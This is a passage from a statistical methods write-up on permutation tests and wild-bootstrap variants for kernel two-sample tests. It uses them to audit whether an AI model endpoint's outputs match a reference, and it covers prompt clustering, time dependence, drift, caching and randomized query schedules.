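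No such bound holds for every set of permutations that is not a group. For example, an auditor might want to let outputs move only between similar prompts. These shuffles do not form a group, because prompt A can resemble B and B can resemble C while A and C have little in common. Barber and Ramdas construct an example of this kind in which the data are fully exchangeable, yet the p-value equals 1/n at least about 18% of the time. With n = 100, at least that share of audits with no real difference would give a p-value of 0.01.

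They fix this by halving the permitted distance and shuffling twice in a row. The data and the copy are then each one random shuffle away from the arrangement in the middle. That arrangement serves as the hidden variable, so the 2α bound applies. Ramdas and colleagues' earlier correction gives the full α guarantee for any fixed set of permutations. It draws one extra permutation at random, inverts it, and combines the inverse with every shuffle. But all the shuffles then depend on that single draw, so two auditors with the same data can get quite different p-values even with a huge number of shuffles.

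Barber and Ramdas also bound the false-positive rate when the copies come from nearly the right distribution. An ideal copy is a fresh draw from the null distribution, possibly restricted to datasets that match the real one on some summary, such as the collection of outputs to each prompt. They measure the distance from this ideal by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the joint distribution of the data and an actual copy is within ε of the joint distribution of the data and an ideal copy, the false-positive rate is at most α + √(2ε). If the distribution of the copy given the data is within ε of the ideal for practically every dataset, and not just on average, the bound improves to α + ε. At α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the bounds are 19% and 6%.

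Neither version justifies naive permutation in the same-prompt layout. With 25 prompts and ten outputs per prompt in each arm, a free shuffle preserves the equal counts with probability below 10^-17. If the prompts are part of the data, ε is practically 1 and the bound is uninformative.

### Block permutations with other aims

*Restricted Block Permutation for Two-Sample Testing* (Ho, 2025) uses blocks to gain power, assuming that the observations are exchangeable. The method groups similar observations into blocks, picks representatives from each, and swaps single observations between the arms only if they come from different blocks. Within-prompt permutation, by contrast, forbids swaps across blocks. One of Ho's swaps changes the MMD much less than a full reshuffle does, and Ho uses this to derive smaller rejection thresholds. Because the swaps do not form a group, the test relies on Ramdas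 and colleagues' correction to be valid, and that correction requires a set of permutations chosen without looking at the outputs. If the blocks were prompts, Ho's swaps would mix outputs that have different distributions, and the guarantee would not apply.

Senanayake and Jeganathan (2025), in *A Robust Nonparametric Framework for Detecting Repeated Spatial Patterns*, work with dependent data. They compare regions of tissue with the MMD and move whole blocks between regions, as in whole-prompt permutation. But they form the blocks by clustering the measured values, not by a known source of dependence. In their simulations, the median false-positive rate and the median rate of missed differences were both zero, but the differences were very large, with averages of 4 and 10 and a variance parameter of 1. The test is probably conservative, because moving blocks of similar values whole keeps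 the shuffled arms far apart, so it could miss smaller differences. An auditor who copied the method would group refusals with refusals, when outputs should be grouped by the prompts, seeds and sessions that produced them.

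## The wild bootstrap as an alternative to permutation

A permutation test needs a set of rearrangements that leave the joint distribution of the outputs unchanged. The wild bootstrap keeps every output in place and multiplies the terms of the statistic by random numbers. Multiplying by random signs is another way to swap labels, and the test is exact whenever the swaps are valid. Other multipliers can handle data for which no swap is valid, such as a long series in which neighboring outputs resemble each other, but they are accurate only in large samples.

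### How random signs carry out swaps

If both arms have n outputs, the auditor can match them up in pairs $z_i=(a_i,b_i)$. The V-statistic is then an average over all combinations of two pairs, as Key, Gretton and colleagues (2021), in *Composite Goodness-of-fit Tests with Kernels*, write it:

$$V=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}h(z_i,z_j),\qquad h(z_i,z_j)=k(a_i,a_j)-k(a_i,b_j)-k(a_j,b_i)+k(b_i,b_j)$$

Let $d_i=\phi(a_i)-\phi(b_i)$ be the difference between the features of the two outputs in pair i. Multiplying out the inner product of $d_i$ and $d_j$ gives exactly the four terms of h, so V is the squared length of the average difference. The wild bootstrap draws a multiplier $W_i$ for each pair and computes

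$$V^*=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}W_iW_j\,h(z_i,z_j)=\Bigl\lVert\frac1n\sum_i W_i d_i\Bigr\rVert^2$$

The auditor repeats this many times and compares V with the simulated values, as in a permutation test.

Suppose each $W_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Setting $W_i=-1$ turns $d_i$ into $-d_i$, which has the same effect as swapping the two outputs in pair i. V* is therefore the value of V after the auditor swaps every pair for which $W_i=-1$. If the signs are independent, each pair is swapped with probability one half, independently of the others.

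In the cat-and-dog example, we can pair "the cat sat" with "the dog sat" as $z_1$, and "the cat ran" with "a dog slept" as $z_2$. This gives $h(z_1,z_1)=2$, $h(z_2,z_2)=6$ and $h(z_1,z_2)=2$, so V = (2 + 6 + 2 + 2)/4 = 3, as before. Giving the pairs opposite signs changes V* to (2 + 6 − 2 − 2)/4 = 1, which is the value of V when the members of one pair switch arms. V* is 3 for the two of the four sign patterns in which both signs match, so p = 1/2. Free permutation gave 1/3 because it also allowed the third split, which puts both members of a pair in the same arm.

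*Kernel-Based Evaluation of Conditional Biological Sequence Models* (Glaser, Paul and colleagues, 2024) proves the equivalence by checking each combination of signs, then shows that the test is exact. If each pair's outputs come from the same distribution given their shared input, the observed and simulated statistics are exchangeable, so with ties broken at random, the false-positive rate equals α at any sample size. *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (Schrab, Kim and colleagues, 2023) also proves that an MMD test with either permutations or a wild bootstrap controls false positives at any sample size, and *Compress Then Test* (2023) attributes the guarantee for equal arms to exchangeability. These guarantees are for signs and fail if the swaps are not valid.

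In the same-prompt layout, pairing outputs to the same prompt makes the prompt effects cancel within each $d_i$ under the fixed-prompt null. The simulated V then has the same average as the real one, and the test avoids the power loss of naive permutation. But if the two files list the prompts in different orders and the auditor pairs outputs line by line, the prompt effects remain in the differences and the test again rejects too rarely.

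In the separate-prompt layout, pairing outputs cannot cancel the prompt effects, so a test that uses one sign per pair raises about as many false alarms as naive permutation.

### One sign per prompt

Now give all the pairs from prompt i the same sign $s_i$. With equal counts in the same-prompt layout and a kernel that compares only the responses,

$$V^*=\Bigl\lVert\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^G s_i(\bar a_i-\bar b_i)\Bigr\rVert^2$$

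A negative $s_i$ swaps all outputs to prompt i between the two arms. Using one sign per prompt is therefore the same as swapping labels by prompt, with the same p-values and the same condition for exactness. How the auditor pairs outputs within a prompt doesn't matter, because the formula uses only the prompt's average difference.

Because of this equivalence, the wild bootstrap has the same weakness as the label swap when the kernel is prompt-matching, since every sign pattern leaves V unchanged. Normally distributed multipliers make the simulated values vary but don't solve the problem. V* becomes $\frac1{G^2}\sum_i W_i^2\lVert\bar a_i-\bar b_i\rVert^2$, and since $W_i^2$ has mean 1, the simulated values center on V itself. With 25 prompts that contribute equally, the p-value is about 0.46 no matter how much the models differ.

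Glaser and colleagues avoid this with a kernel that multiplies the similarity of two outputs by the similarity of their inputs. They test ProteinMPNN, a model that generates amino-acid sequences for a given protein structure, by pairing one real sequence with one sampled sequence per structure. Two similar but distinct structures have a positive kernel value, so swaps can change the statistic even with a single pair per input. An auditor could do the same with prompts to detect a model that refuses more medical requests and fewer legal ones, if the list has several prompts of each kind and the kernel treats medical and legal prompts as dissimilar.

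### Gaussian multipliers with few prompts

Many wild bootstraps draw the multipliers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The simulated statistic then has the right average, but no swap corresponds to a multiplier of 0.4 or −1.7, so the exactness proof no longer applies. In the earlier refusal example, with differences of 1, 1, 2 and 1 for the four prompts, the sum of the multiplied differences is normal with mean 0 and variance 7. The sum's absolute value is at least 5 with probability 0.059, less than half the exact p-value of 0.125.

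Another choice is whether to center the multipliers by subtracting their average, $\tilde W_i=W_i-\bar W$. Centering removes the observed average difference from the simulation, since $\sum_i\tilde W_i d_i=\sum_i W_i(d_i-\bar d)$. This increases power, because a real difference between the models no longer raises the threshold. But under the null, the average difference is noise, and removing it makes the threshold too low.

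The next table gives false-positive rates at the 5% level, calculated for one feature direction and normally distributed prompt differences with mean zero.

| Shared prompts | Random signs | Gaussian, uncentered | Gaussian, centered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.3% | 19% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.2% | 9.6% |
| 25 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 6.7% |

With four prompts, the wild bootstrap with random signs never rejects, because its smallest possible p-value is too large. But the uncentered Gaussian version is not always conservative. If the four differences always have the same size and only their directions vary, all four point the same way one time in eight. The Gaussian p-value is then 0.046, which gives a false-positive rate of 12.5%. An auditor with only a few shared prompts should use random signs and accept that the test may be unable to reject.

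### What each version needs under the prompt-population null

If the models need to agree only on average, one sign per pair of outputs is the wrong choice, for the same reason as within-prompt permutation. The signs vary within a prompt, so they break up any consistent difference between the two models on that prompt. In the earlier case with m = 10, ρ = 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' prompt effects, the real V averages 2.6 times the simulated V, and the false-positive rate with one direction is about 22%.

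Using one multiplier per prompt keeps each prompt's differences together. This method requires that the prompts be independent draws from the population and that each prompt's average difference have mean zero and finite variance. Under those conditions, the test becomes accurate as the number of prompts grows, with either random signs or Gaussian multipliers. With random signs, it is also exact whenever the label-swap test is exact.

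When it isn't, the earlier example with three types of prompt shows the size of the error. Model P's refusal rates were 30%, 0% and 0%, and model Q's were all 10%. If the auditor collects enough outputs per prompt to measure these rates almost exactly, the difference is +20 points on a third of prompts and −10 points on the rest. With six random prompts, the sign test rejects at the 5% level only if all six differences have the same sign, which happens 8.9% of the time. With 25 prompts, the rejection rate falls to 6.3%, and Gaussian multipliers without centering give the same rate.

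*A general framework for the analysis of kernel-based tests* (Fernández and Rivera, 2022) gives conditions for such large-sample results. Each feature's test statistic must become normal as the sample grows, the variances must sum to a finite value over all features, and the features beyond the first few must contribute little. The kernel statistic then approaches a weighted sum of squared normal variables. The same proof method covers the bootstrapped statistic.

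### Multipliers for data in time order

*A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton, 2014) developed the method for time series, to test whether two series have the same distribution at any single moment when each observation depends on those just before it. Shuffling the observations destroys that dependence, which leads to false alarms.

Their multipliers form a time series too. Starting from a standard normal $W_0$, each multiplier is a weighted sum of the one before it and fresh standard normal noise $\varepsilon_t$:

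$$W_t=e^{-1/l}\,W_{t-1}+\sqrt{1-e^{-2/l}}\;\varepsilon_t$$

Every $W_t$ has variance 1, and two multipliers r steps apart have correlation $e^{-r/l}$, which fades more slowly when the length l is larger. At l = 20, the correlation is 0.95 for neighbors, 0.37 at 20 steps and 0.05 at 60 steps.

To see why this works, average the simulated statistic over the multipliers, holding the data fixed:

$$\mathbb{E}[V^*\mid \text{data}]=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{s,t}e^{-|s-t|/l}\,h(z_s,z_t)$$

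Pairs that are close in time keep nearly their full weight, so their dependence enters the simulated variance. Distant pairs lose their weight, but under the null hypothesis they are almost independent, so h averages about zero for them. The length l must therefore exceed the range of the dependence but be small relative to the series length n. In the theory, l grows without limit as n grows, while l/n goes to zero.

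The large-sample proof makes three assumptions about the data and the kernel.

- The series is stationary, meaning that any stretch of it has the same joint distribution wherever it starts. An update by the provider partway through collection can break this.
- Dependence fades quickly with time. The proof measures how much the past can affect observations at least r steps ahead by a coefficient τ(r), and requires $\sum_r r^2\sqrt{\tau(r)}$ to be finite. If τ(r) falls as a power of r, it has to fall faster than $r^{-6}$.
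- The kernel is bounded and Lipschitz continuous, so a small change in an output can change the kernel value only a little. The Hamming kernel on outputs of limited length meets this condition, since changing one token changes the count of matches by at most one.

Under these assumptions, the simulated statistic and the real one have the same limiting distribution when the null is true. When the distributions differ and the kernel can detect the difference, V approaches the squared MMD while the simulated values shrink toward zero, so power approaches 100%. When the arms are the same size, the two series may also depend on each other, because the theorem treats each pair as a single observation.

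The theory behind the wild bootstrap does not guarantee the false-positive rate at a given sample size. A reviewer of *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* objected to the word "control" because some measured false-positive rates were above the nominal level, and Chwialkowski and colleagues agreed that their analysis concerns large samples. The reviewer also asked about correlated random signs. Chwialkowski and colleagues replied that other researchers had used them, but that someone would need to check whether the proof covers them.

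### Arms of unequal size

With unequal arms, the outputs can't all be paired. Chwialkowski and colleagues instead draw a separate series of multipliers for each arm and center each series. The simulated statistic is

$$V^*=\Bigl\lVert\frac1{n_a}\sum_i\tilde W^a_i\phi(a_i)-\frac1{n_b}\sum_j\tilde W^b_j\phi(b_j)\Bigr\rVert^2$$

and multiplying it out gives

$$V^*=\frac1{n_a^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde W^a_i\tilde W^a_jk(a_i,a_j)+\frac1{n_b^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde W^b_i\tilde W^b_jk(b_i,b_j)-\frac2{n_an_b}\sum_{i,j}\tilde W^a_i\tilde W^b_jk(a_i,b_j)$$

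The second term in their printed formula has a minus sign and the divisor $n_a^2$. Both appear to be misprints, because the squared distance, which is also written out in their appendix, requires a plus sign and $n_b^2$. Coding the formula as printed gives a threshold that is too low. With equal arms, independent data and one feature direction, the false-positive rate at the 5% level would be about 13%, and it would be higher with richer kernels.

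Centering is essential when the two arms have independent multipliers. In the paired version, the two outputs in a pair share a multiplier, so the average features common to both arms cancel. With independent multipliers they don't cancel, and the simulated statistic includes a random multiple of those average features. Suppose a response-only kernel counts padding as agreement, so that even unrelated outputs match in 80% of positions. With independent multipliers and no centering, the simulated V would average five times what it should, and the test would miss most real differences.

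The proof for unequal arms also requires the two series to be independent of each other, which may not hold when an auditor collects both arms at the same time from one busy server.

### The experiments

Chwialkowski and colleagues ran their first experiment on output from a Gibbs sampler, an algorithm that draws from a distribution by updating one coordinate at a time. Successive draws resemble each other, and researchers often need to check whether a sampler has reached its target distribution. The target was a two-dimensional normal distribution with variances of 15.5 and a covariance of 14.5. Each arm had 500 observations, either independent draws from the target or one draw per full pass of the sampler. The tests used a Gaussian kernel, a length of 20 and a 5% level. Both arms followed the same distribution, so every rejection was a false positive.

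| Arms | Permutation | Wild bootstrap, uncentered | Wild bootstrap, centered | Wild bootstrap, separate centered multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, independent | 4.0% | 1.2% | 7.0% | 2.5% |
| Independent, Gibbs | 52.8% | 5.2% | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| Gibbs, Gibbs | 68.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 11.0% |

The permutation rates are close to what the design-effect calculation predicts. The correlation between the two coordinates is 14.5/15.5, or about 0.935, so a coordinate's values on successive passes have a correlation of 0.935², or 0.875. This multiplies the variance of the coordinate's average by (1 + 0.875)/(1 − 0.875) = 15. With one feature direction, a ratio of 15 gives a false-positive rate of 61%. If only one arm comes from the sampler, the ratio is 8 and the rate is 49%.

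The rates come from at least 200 trials each, so a test with a true rate of 5% could easily show 3.5% or 6.5%. The uncentered version's 5.2% and 6.0% are therefore consistent with a correct test, but rates of 10% or 11% are not. When the researchers shifted one arm's mean by 2.5 in the first coordinate, every test rejected every time. That shift was so easy to detect that the results don't show whether the wild bootstrap reduces power.

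The second experiment is more informative about power. The researchers synthesized tones at the pitch of treble C, with a waveform that changes slowly from one period to the next. Each observation was one period, recorded as 20 numbers. Under the null, the two arms were independent recordings with the same settings. Under the alternative, one arm had a different smoothness setting, which changes the sound's brightness. The arms had unequal sizes, so the test used separate centered multipliers for each arm, again with a length of 20.

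| Observations per arm | Permutation, no difference | Wild bootstrap, no difference | Wild bootstrap, real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 and 200 | 97.0% | 14.5% | 60.0% |
| 600 and 400 | 96.5% | 12.0% | 89.8% |
| 900 and 600 | 99.5% | 11.4% | 99.5% |

Permutation also rejected 100% of the time when the difference was real, but it rejected almost as often when there was none, so its rejections provide almost no evidence of a difference. The wild bootstrap did distinguish the two cases, although its power is somewhat overstated because a test calibrated to 5% would have had a higher rejection threshold.

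Chwialkowski and colleagues attribute the remaining excess of false positives to centering and note that the excess shrinks as the samples grow. The size of the effect is consistent with this explanation. The mean of n multipliers with dependence length l has a variance of about 2l/n, and centering removes roughly that share of the simulated variance. At l = 20, the share is 20% for an arm of 200 and 7% for an arm of 600. But centering is probably not the only cause, because a length of 20 is also too short to reproduce all of the dependence.

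### Choosing the length

The 2014 theory covers how the length should grow with the sample size, but not what it should be for a given sample. Chwialkowski and colleagues used 20 in both experiments. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2022) uses the same multipliers with a length of 0.5, on data it describes as probably not independent. At that length, neighboring multipliers have a correlation of only 0.14.

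The Gibbs sampler shows how much the choice matters. The next table assumes 500 draws per arm and one feature direction that tracks the average of a coordinate. Multiplying each correlation in the series by the matching correlation between multipliers gives the share of the true variance that the simulation reproduces. The false-positive rates account only for the missing variance, without centering. The last column gives the number of independent multipliers whose average would vary as much as that of the correlated multipliers.

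| Length l | Share of variance reproduced | False-positive rate | Equivalent independent multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 57% | 380 |
| 5 | 40% | 21% | 50 |
| 20 | 73% | 9% | 13 |
| 100 | 93% | 6% | 3 |

A length of 0.5 barely improves on permutation for this series. A length of 100 reproduces nearly all the variance, but it leaves the equivalent of only three independent multipliers, so the test has the same problems as an audit with three prompts. Having few multipliers probably also explains why the uncentered test did better in the experiment than the 9% predicted for a length of 20. With the equivalent of 13 multipliers, it tends to be conservative, and it rejected only 1.2% of the time on independent data.

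An auditor can estimate the range of the dependence by averaging $h(z_s,z_t)$ at each distance in time. The length should be several times the distance at which this average becomes negligible, and the series should be many times longer than that. It helps to report the p-value for several lengths chosen before seeing the results. If the conclusion depends on the length, the series is too short to settle the question.

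### Why multipliers in file order do not fit prompts

Treating the rows of a results file as a time series doesn't properly account for prompt clusters. The dependence between two multipliers is then determined only by the distance between their rows, but two outputs to the same prompt are equally related whether they are one row apart or a hundred.

Suppose the separate-prompt layout has 25 prompts per arm, ten outputs per prompt, ρ = 0.3 and l = 20, and the file groups the outputs by prompt. The multipliers for a prompt's first and tenth outputs have a correlation of 0.64, which should be 1 under the cluster structure. The multipliers for the last output to one prompt and the first output to the next have a correlation of 0.95, which should be 0. The simulation still captures most of the prompt effect, and the false-positive rate with one direction and no centering is about 7%.

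Now suppose that the auditor's script ran through the whole prompt list ten times. The file contains the same outputs, but consecutive outputs to the same prompt are 25 rows apart. Their multipliers have a correlation of 0.29, which falls to 0.08 for outputs two repetitions apart, and the false-positive rate rises to about 26%. Sorting the file changes the p-value even though the evidence is the same.

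A longer length can't solve this. The outputs to prompt 1 are in rows 1, 26, 51 and so on up to 226, so a length that covers them all would be as long as the file. The assumptions of the 2014 theory also fail, because the dependence between outputs to one prompt doesn't weaken as the rows get farther apart.

### One multiplier per prompt in practice

The bootstrap should instead draw one multiplier per prompt, so that the multipliers have a correlation of 1 within a prompt and 0 between prompts. Statisticians already do this in studies that measure each subject repeatedly. *Wild Bootstrapping Rank-Based Procedures* (2017) uses the same random sign for all of a subject's measurements so that the simulation reproduces the correlations among them. It proves that the resulting test is accurate in large samples.

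*Continuous-time learning of probability distributions* (Álvarez-López and Matabuena, March 2026) applies the idea to the MMD in an analysis of a diabetes trial. The trial randomly assigned 102 children aged 2 to 5 with type 1 diabetes to 13 weeks of either an automated insulin pump (68 children) or standard care (34 children). Glucose monitors took a reading every five minutes, or about 2,000 a week for each child. Treating these readings as independent would have greatly overstated the effective sample size.

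The researchers summarized each child's glucose distribution by the weights of five typical patterns, and followed those weights from week 1.5 to week 11.5. The kernel compared two children's entire trajectories. For each simulated statistic, they drew one random sign per child, centered the signs within each arm, and multiplied each kernel value by the two children's centered signs. Each child kept the same sign throughout the follow-up tests of single patterns and weeks.

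The main comparison had 62 children with the pump and 31 with standard care. The squared MMD was 0.130, and none of 9,999 simulated values reached it, so p = 0.0001, the lowest value possible with that many simulations. A comparison of how much each child's condition had changed since before the trial, with 55 and 25 children, gave the same p-value.

In an audit, the prompts take the place of the children and the outputs take the place of the glucose readings. No child was in both arms, so the matching case is the separate-prompt layout. With $G_a$ and $G_b$ prompts in the two arms and a centered sign for each prompt, the simulated statistic is

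$$V^*=\Bigl\lVert\frac1{G_a}\sum_i\tilde s_i\,\bar a_i-\frac1{G_b}\sum_j\tilde t_j\,\bar b_j\Bigr\rVert^2$$

The auditor can average the kernel values for each pair of prompts once and reuse that much smaller table in every simulation. Centering the signs multiplies each arm's simulated variance by 1 − 1/G, which makes it 4% too small with 25 prompts. The auditor can correct this by multiplying each arm's centered signs by $\sqrt{G/(G-1)}$, although the test is still not exact.

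Whole-prompt permutation is exact when its conditions hold, so it is usually the better choice for this layout. The researchers in the diabetes trial could also have used this approach by shuffling children between the arms while keeping each child's data together. Their p-value was so low that the choice probably made little difference.

Multipliers are more useful when the number of outputs varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose both arms answer the same prompts, but failed requests leave one arm with ten outputs to a prompt and the other with four. Swapping labels no longer gives an exact test, and restoring exactness means discarding outputs. Under the fixed-prompt null, however, the difference between the two arms' averages on each prompt still has mean zero. If the statistic gives every prompt equal weight and the differences are independent across prompts, uncentered multipliers reproduce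 its variance on average. With dozens of prompts, the auditor can therefore keep all the outputs and rely on the large-sample approximation.

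## Outputs that depend on when they were collected

An auditor can shuffle outputs in groups that share a prompt, seed or session, but collection time doesn't divide outputs into clear groups, because a service can change a little with every call. If the service is stable and only neighboring outputs resemble each other, resampling can correct the test. If the service drifts while the auditor collects both arms, the auditor has to compare outputs from the same period. If each arm comes from a different period, no permutation or bootstrap method can distinguish a change of model from a change of service.

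The examples below compare an endpoint with itself, so every rejection is a false alarm. Each arm has 200 outputs, and the test uses one feature and a 5% significance level. The false alarm rates come from the same normal approximation as the earlier rates for prompts.

### Neighboring outputs that resemble each other

Suppose the service is stable except that the feature has a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive calls, and this correlation halves with each further step. The false-positive rate of naive permutation then depends on the order in which the auditor made the calls.

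| Order of calls | Real V relative to shuffled V | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One arm, then the other | 3 | 26% |
| Strictly alternating | 1/3 | under 0.1% |
| Random | 1 | 5% |

When an arm's calls are consecutive, the correlations within it add up, and the ratio is 1 + 2(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 3. When calls alternate between the arms, an output's nearest neighbors are in the other arm, so every second correlation is subtracted and the ratio falls to 1/3. A test on outputs collected this way would miss most real differences. When the calls are in random order, the correlations within and between the arms cancel on average.

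An auditor who has already collected one arm after the other can use a wild bootstrap with autocorrelated multipliers or permute blocks of time.

### Time blocks and their length

In time-block permutation, the auditor cuts the pooled series into blocks of L consecutive outputs, with a cut where one arm ends and the other begins, then shuffles whole blocks between the arms, just as whole-prompt permutation shuffles prompts. The test would be exact if the blocks were exchangeable, but they are only approximately so because the last output of one block resembles the first output of the next. Leaving a gap between blocks during collection reduces this resemblance.

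Shuffling short blocks removes too much of the dependence between neighboring outputs. In the example above, blocks of 5 reproduce 74% of the true variance and give a false-positive rate of about 9%. Blocks of 10 reproduce 87% and give a rate of about 7%, and blocks of 20 reproduce 93% and give about 6%. But with blocks of 20, each arm of 200 outputs has only ten blocks to shuffle.

*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) measured this trade-off in simulations of a test that scans a series for a change. When the test shuffled single observations, it detected a change at the 5% level in 488 of 1,000 autocorrelated series that had none.

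| Block length | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (single observations) | 48.8% |
| 5 | 10.4% |
| 10 | 7.3% |
| 15 | 5.5% |
| 20 | 4.5% |

Power fell as the blocks got longer, and a block length of 20 left only six blocks in the series. A scan can still work with six blocks because its result depends on their order. A comparison of two arms with three blocks each can never reject at the 5% level, just as a comparison with three prompts per arm cannot.

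The right block length depends on how strong the dependence is. *Change-Point Detection under Dependence Based on Two-Sample U-Statistics* (2013) used blocks of nine on series of 200 observations. These worked until the correlation between neighboring observations reached 0.8, when the tests rejected too often. Lengthening the blocks as the estimated correlation rises improved the tests substantially.

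An auditor can also set the block length from an estimate of the autocorrelation time, which is 1 plus twice the sum of the correlations at successive distances, counting only those before the first that is zero or negative. It is 3 in the example above. *DOMIC* (2026), which tests for changes in how two series depend on each other, bases its block length on this estimate. On autocorrelated data, shuffling single pairs gave a false-positive rate of 24.5%, and block permutation reduced it to between 3.5% and 5.0%. In another trial, the rate was 9.0% when the data determined the length and 6.5% with either of two fixed lengths. The difference could be due to chance, but an auditor can avoid the possible problem by setting the length from a pilot sample.

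Fixed block boundaries always separate the same neighbors. *Change-point detection for multivariate and non-Euclidean data with local dependency* (2019) instead joins the ends of the series into a circle and cuts it into blocks from a random starting point for each shuffle. This suits a scan for an unknown change point, but in a two-arm test some blocks would contain outputs from both arms, so the arms as collected would not be among the possible arrangements.

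### Drift that both arms share

Suppose the endpoint refuses 10% of requests in the morning and 30% in the afternoon, and that successive calls are otherwise independent. If each arm has 100 calls from each half of the day, naive permutation is slightly conservative, with a false-positive rate of 4.3%. But if a rate limit delays the test arm, the reference arm might have 150 morning calls and 50 afternoon calls, while the test arm has 50 and 150. The expected refusal rates are then 15% and 25%, and naive permutation rejects 71% of the time.

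Time blocks don't help here, because morning and afternoon blocks have different distributions. The auditor should instead treat each period as a stratum and shuffle outputs only within it, as in within-prompt permutation. In this example, that restores the test's exactness however the calls are split between morning and afternoon.

Real drift rarely happens in one step, so the windows have to be short enough for the service to stay nearly constant within each one. Both arms also need calls throughout each window. If one arm's calls all come in the first half of each hour-long window, drift within the hour still makes the two arms' outputs differ.

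A service's outputs can vary by the hour even when they have no long-run trend. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) repeatedly gave the same physics task to one dated snapshot of GPT-4o at temperature 1 and scored ten answers each time. The scores showed no significant drift over the study, and weekly averages stayed close to the overall mean. But daily averages differed across the week, and the pattern over the day seemed to depend on the weekday, though the evidence for this dependence is partly visual. An auditor who collects one arm on a Monday morning and the other on a Friday night risks detecting a difference caused by timing, even with a pinned model version.

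### Arms collected at different times

If the reference arm comes entirely from the morning and the test arm entirely from the afternoon, naive permutation rejects more than 99.9% of the time. Shuffling within windows is no longer possible, because each window contains only one arm.

No test on the outputs alone can distinguish a change in the service from a change of model. If the model stays the same but the service's refusal rate rises from 10% to 30%, the data have the same distribution as when the service is stable and the provider replaces the model with one that causes the same rise. Any test rejects equally often in both cases, so a test that keeps its false-positive rate at 5% for every possible change in the service has at most 5% power against a change of model.

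Time blocks and autocorrelated multipliers can be used on arms collected over different periods only by assuming that the service was stable, which the outputs alone can't confirm. An auditor may also settle for the weaker conclusion that an endpoint's outputs don't match the published weights. Gao and colleagues test for this, and a fault in the service then counts as a real difference. But an auditor who wants to say that the provider replaced the model needs to query both models over the same period.

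### Randomizing the order of the queries

The best remedy is to decide at random which model answers each call. The auditor writes a list of query slots, each with a prompt and a planned time, then assigns the slots to the two models by a known random scheme. To get a p-value, the auditor leaves the outputs in their slots, draws new assignments by the same scheme, and recomputes the MMD for each.

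Bojinov and Shephard (2017), in *Time series experiments and causal estimands*, worked out this kind of test for experiments on a single unit over time. Their data came from a hedge fund that randomly gave trading orders to either a human or an algorithm, over a year in ten futures markets. Let w be a full sequence of assignments and $Y_t(w)$ the output that slot t would give under it. The null hypothesis is

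$$Y_t(w)=Y_t(w')\quad\text{for every slot }t\text{ and all sequences }w,w'$$

If this holds, the auditor would have recorded the same list of outputs y under any sequence. The auditor draws the sequence actually used and the B new ones independently from the same scheme, and none of them affects y. The B + 1 statistics are therefore exchangeable, and the usual p-value formula keeps the false-positive rate at or below α. The outputs can drift, follow a daily cycle or depend on one another in any way, because y stays fixed across sequences. The sequences don't have to form a group, because the auditor draws each new one from the scheme instead of rearranging the observed one.

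Two identical models can return different text in the same slot because the sampler picks tokens at random. But we can treat the random numbers as belonging to the slot rather than the model, so that identical models would return the same text there. More generally, the test is exact if the joint distribution of all the outputs is the same for every sequence of model assignments, since the assignment is then independent of the outputs.

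In the example with morning and afternoon calls, suppose the auditor picks 200 of the 400 slots at random for the reference arm. That arm gets 100 morning slots on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Some real assignments will be lopsided, but redrawn assignments are lopsided just as often, so the test accounts for the imbalance.

The redraws have to follow the scheme that the auditor used:

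- If the auditor chose half of all slots at random, naive permutation is the correct test.
- If the auditor grouped the slots into adjacent pairs with the same prompt and flipped a coin for the order within each pair, only swaps within pairs are valid. This design also removes most of the drift from the comparison, so it can increase power.
- If the auditor drew one model for each hour, whole hours have to move together.

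A permutation test can still give too many false positives if its shuffling doesn't match how the calls were randomized. Suppose the auditor makes 20 calls an hour for 20 hours and assigns ten of the hours at random to each model, but then shuffles single outputs. If the hour accounts for 10% of the variance, the design effect is 2.9 and the false-positive rate is about 25%. The test is exact if the auditor instead shuffles whole hours, redrawing at random which ten belong to each model.

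### How caches and sessions break the guarantee

The null hypothesis requires that the output in a slot not depend on which models the auditor queried in earlier slots. A cache can violate this requirement. Suppose two identical models answer a prompt "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the provider stores each model's first reply under the model's name. The auditor puts the prompt to each model twice, in random order. Each arm then contains two copies of one reply, and half the time that reply differs between the arms. As in the earlier example of two prompts with fixed answers, a test at level 1/3 rejects half the time. If the provider stores replies by prompt alone, all four outputs match, and the test can't detect any difference between the models.

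Persistent sessions cause a similar problem. If the auditor's script keeps one connection open per model, sticky routing may tie each model to one server for the whole audit. Randomizing the order of calls then can't separate the server's effect from the model's. Opening a new session for every call is safer, as is using each prompt only once within the lifetime of a cache entry. When persistent sessions are unavoidable, the auditor can assign whole sessions to models at random and redraw that assignment by whole session in the permutation test.

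Economists call such lasting influence carryover. It is a common concern in switchback experiments, which switch an entire system between policies over successive blocks of time. A ride-hailing company might test a pricing rule this way, and drivers who move under one price would then affect later trips under another. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, say that carryover has order m if the outcome depends only on the current assignment and the previous m assignments.

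Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, give an exact test that tolerates carryover of known length. Its null hypothesis is weaker. In an audit it would mean that a slot gives the same output when every query goes to model A as when every query goes to model B, with no claim about mixed sequences. The auditor would proceed as follows:

1. Before drawing the assignments, group neighboring blocks of calls into sections.
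2. After the draw, keep only the sections in which every block happened to go to the same model.
3. Drop the first m outputs of each section that remains, since earlier queries may have influenced them.
4. Redraw the model for each remaining section as a whole, and leave all other assignments as they were.

In their simulations, this test rejected a true null close to 5% of the time, even with very heavy-tailed noise. The plain randomization test could reject too often because outcomes under mixed sequences differed from those under constant ones.

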